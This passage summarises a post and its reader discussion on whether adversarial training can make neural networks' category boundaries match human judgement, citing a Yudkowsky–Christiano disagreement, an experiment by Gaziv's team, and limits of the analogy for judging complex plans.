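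The post also describes a 2018 disagreement between two alignment researchers. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected networks trained on human-labelled examples to keep strange flaws that a powerful search could find, however much computing power went into the networks. Paul Christiano guessed that adversarial training would probably work with enough data and a large enough network. The post tentatively counts the experiment by Gaziv's team in Christiano's favour, since adversarial training had brought the networks' boundaries closer to people's.

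Readers of the post raised several objections. One argued that adversarial training fixes individual failures without fixing their cause. The training also requires a limit on what the attacker may change and a known correct answer for each altered input, and it is unclear what the limit would be for an AI system that can act freely in the world. Work by Gaziv's team suggests that human judgement may also have exploitable flaws. Another commenter doubted that categories such as "profitable business plan" have boundaries smooth enough for any classifier to be robust. Someone replied that a complicated boundary can still be learnable.

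Others discussed whether the mismatch between networks and people shrinks as networks grow. One commenter cited a very large vision transformer with a shape bias of 87%, compared with 96% for people, but suspected that deliberate changes to training and design, rather than size, caused the improvement.

The analogy is weakest where human judgement is hard to obtain. Anyone can see that a patched photograph still shows a banana, so researchers can easily count a classifier's mistakes. Experts could take months to judge the consequences of a complicated plan, and they might still disagree.
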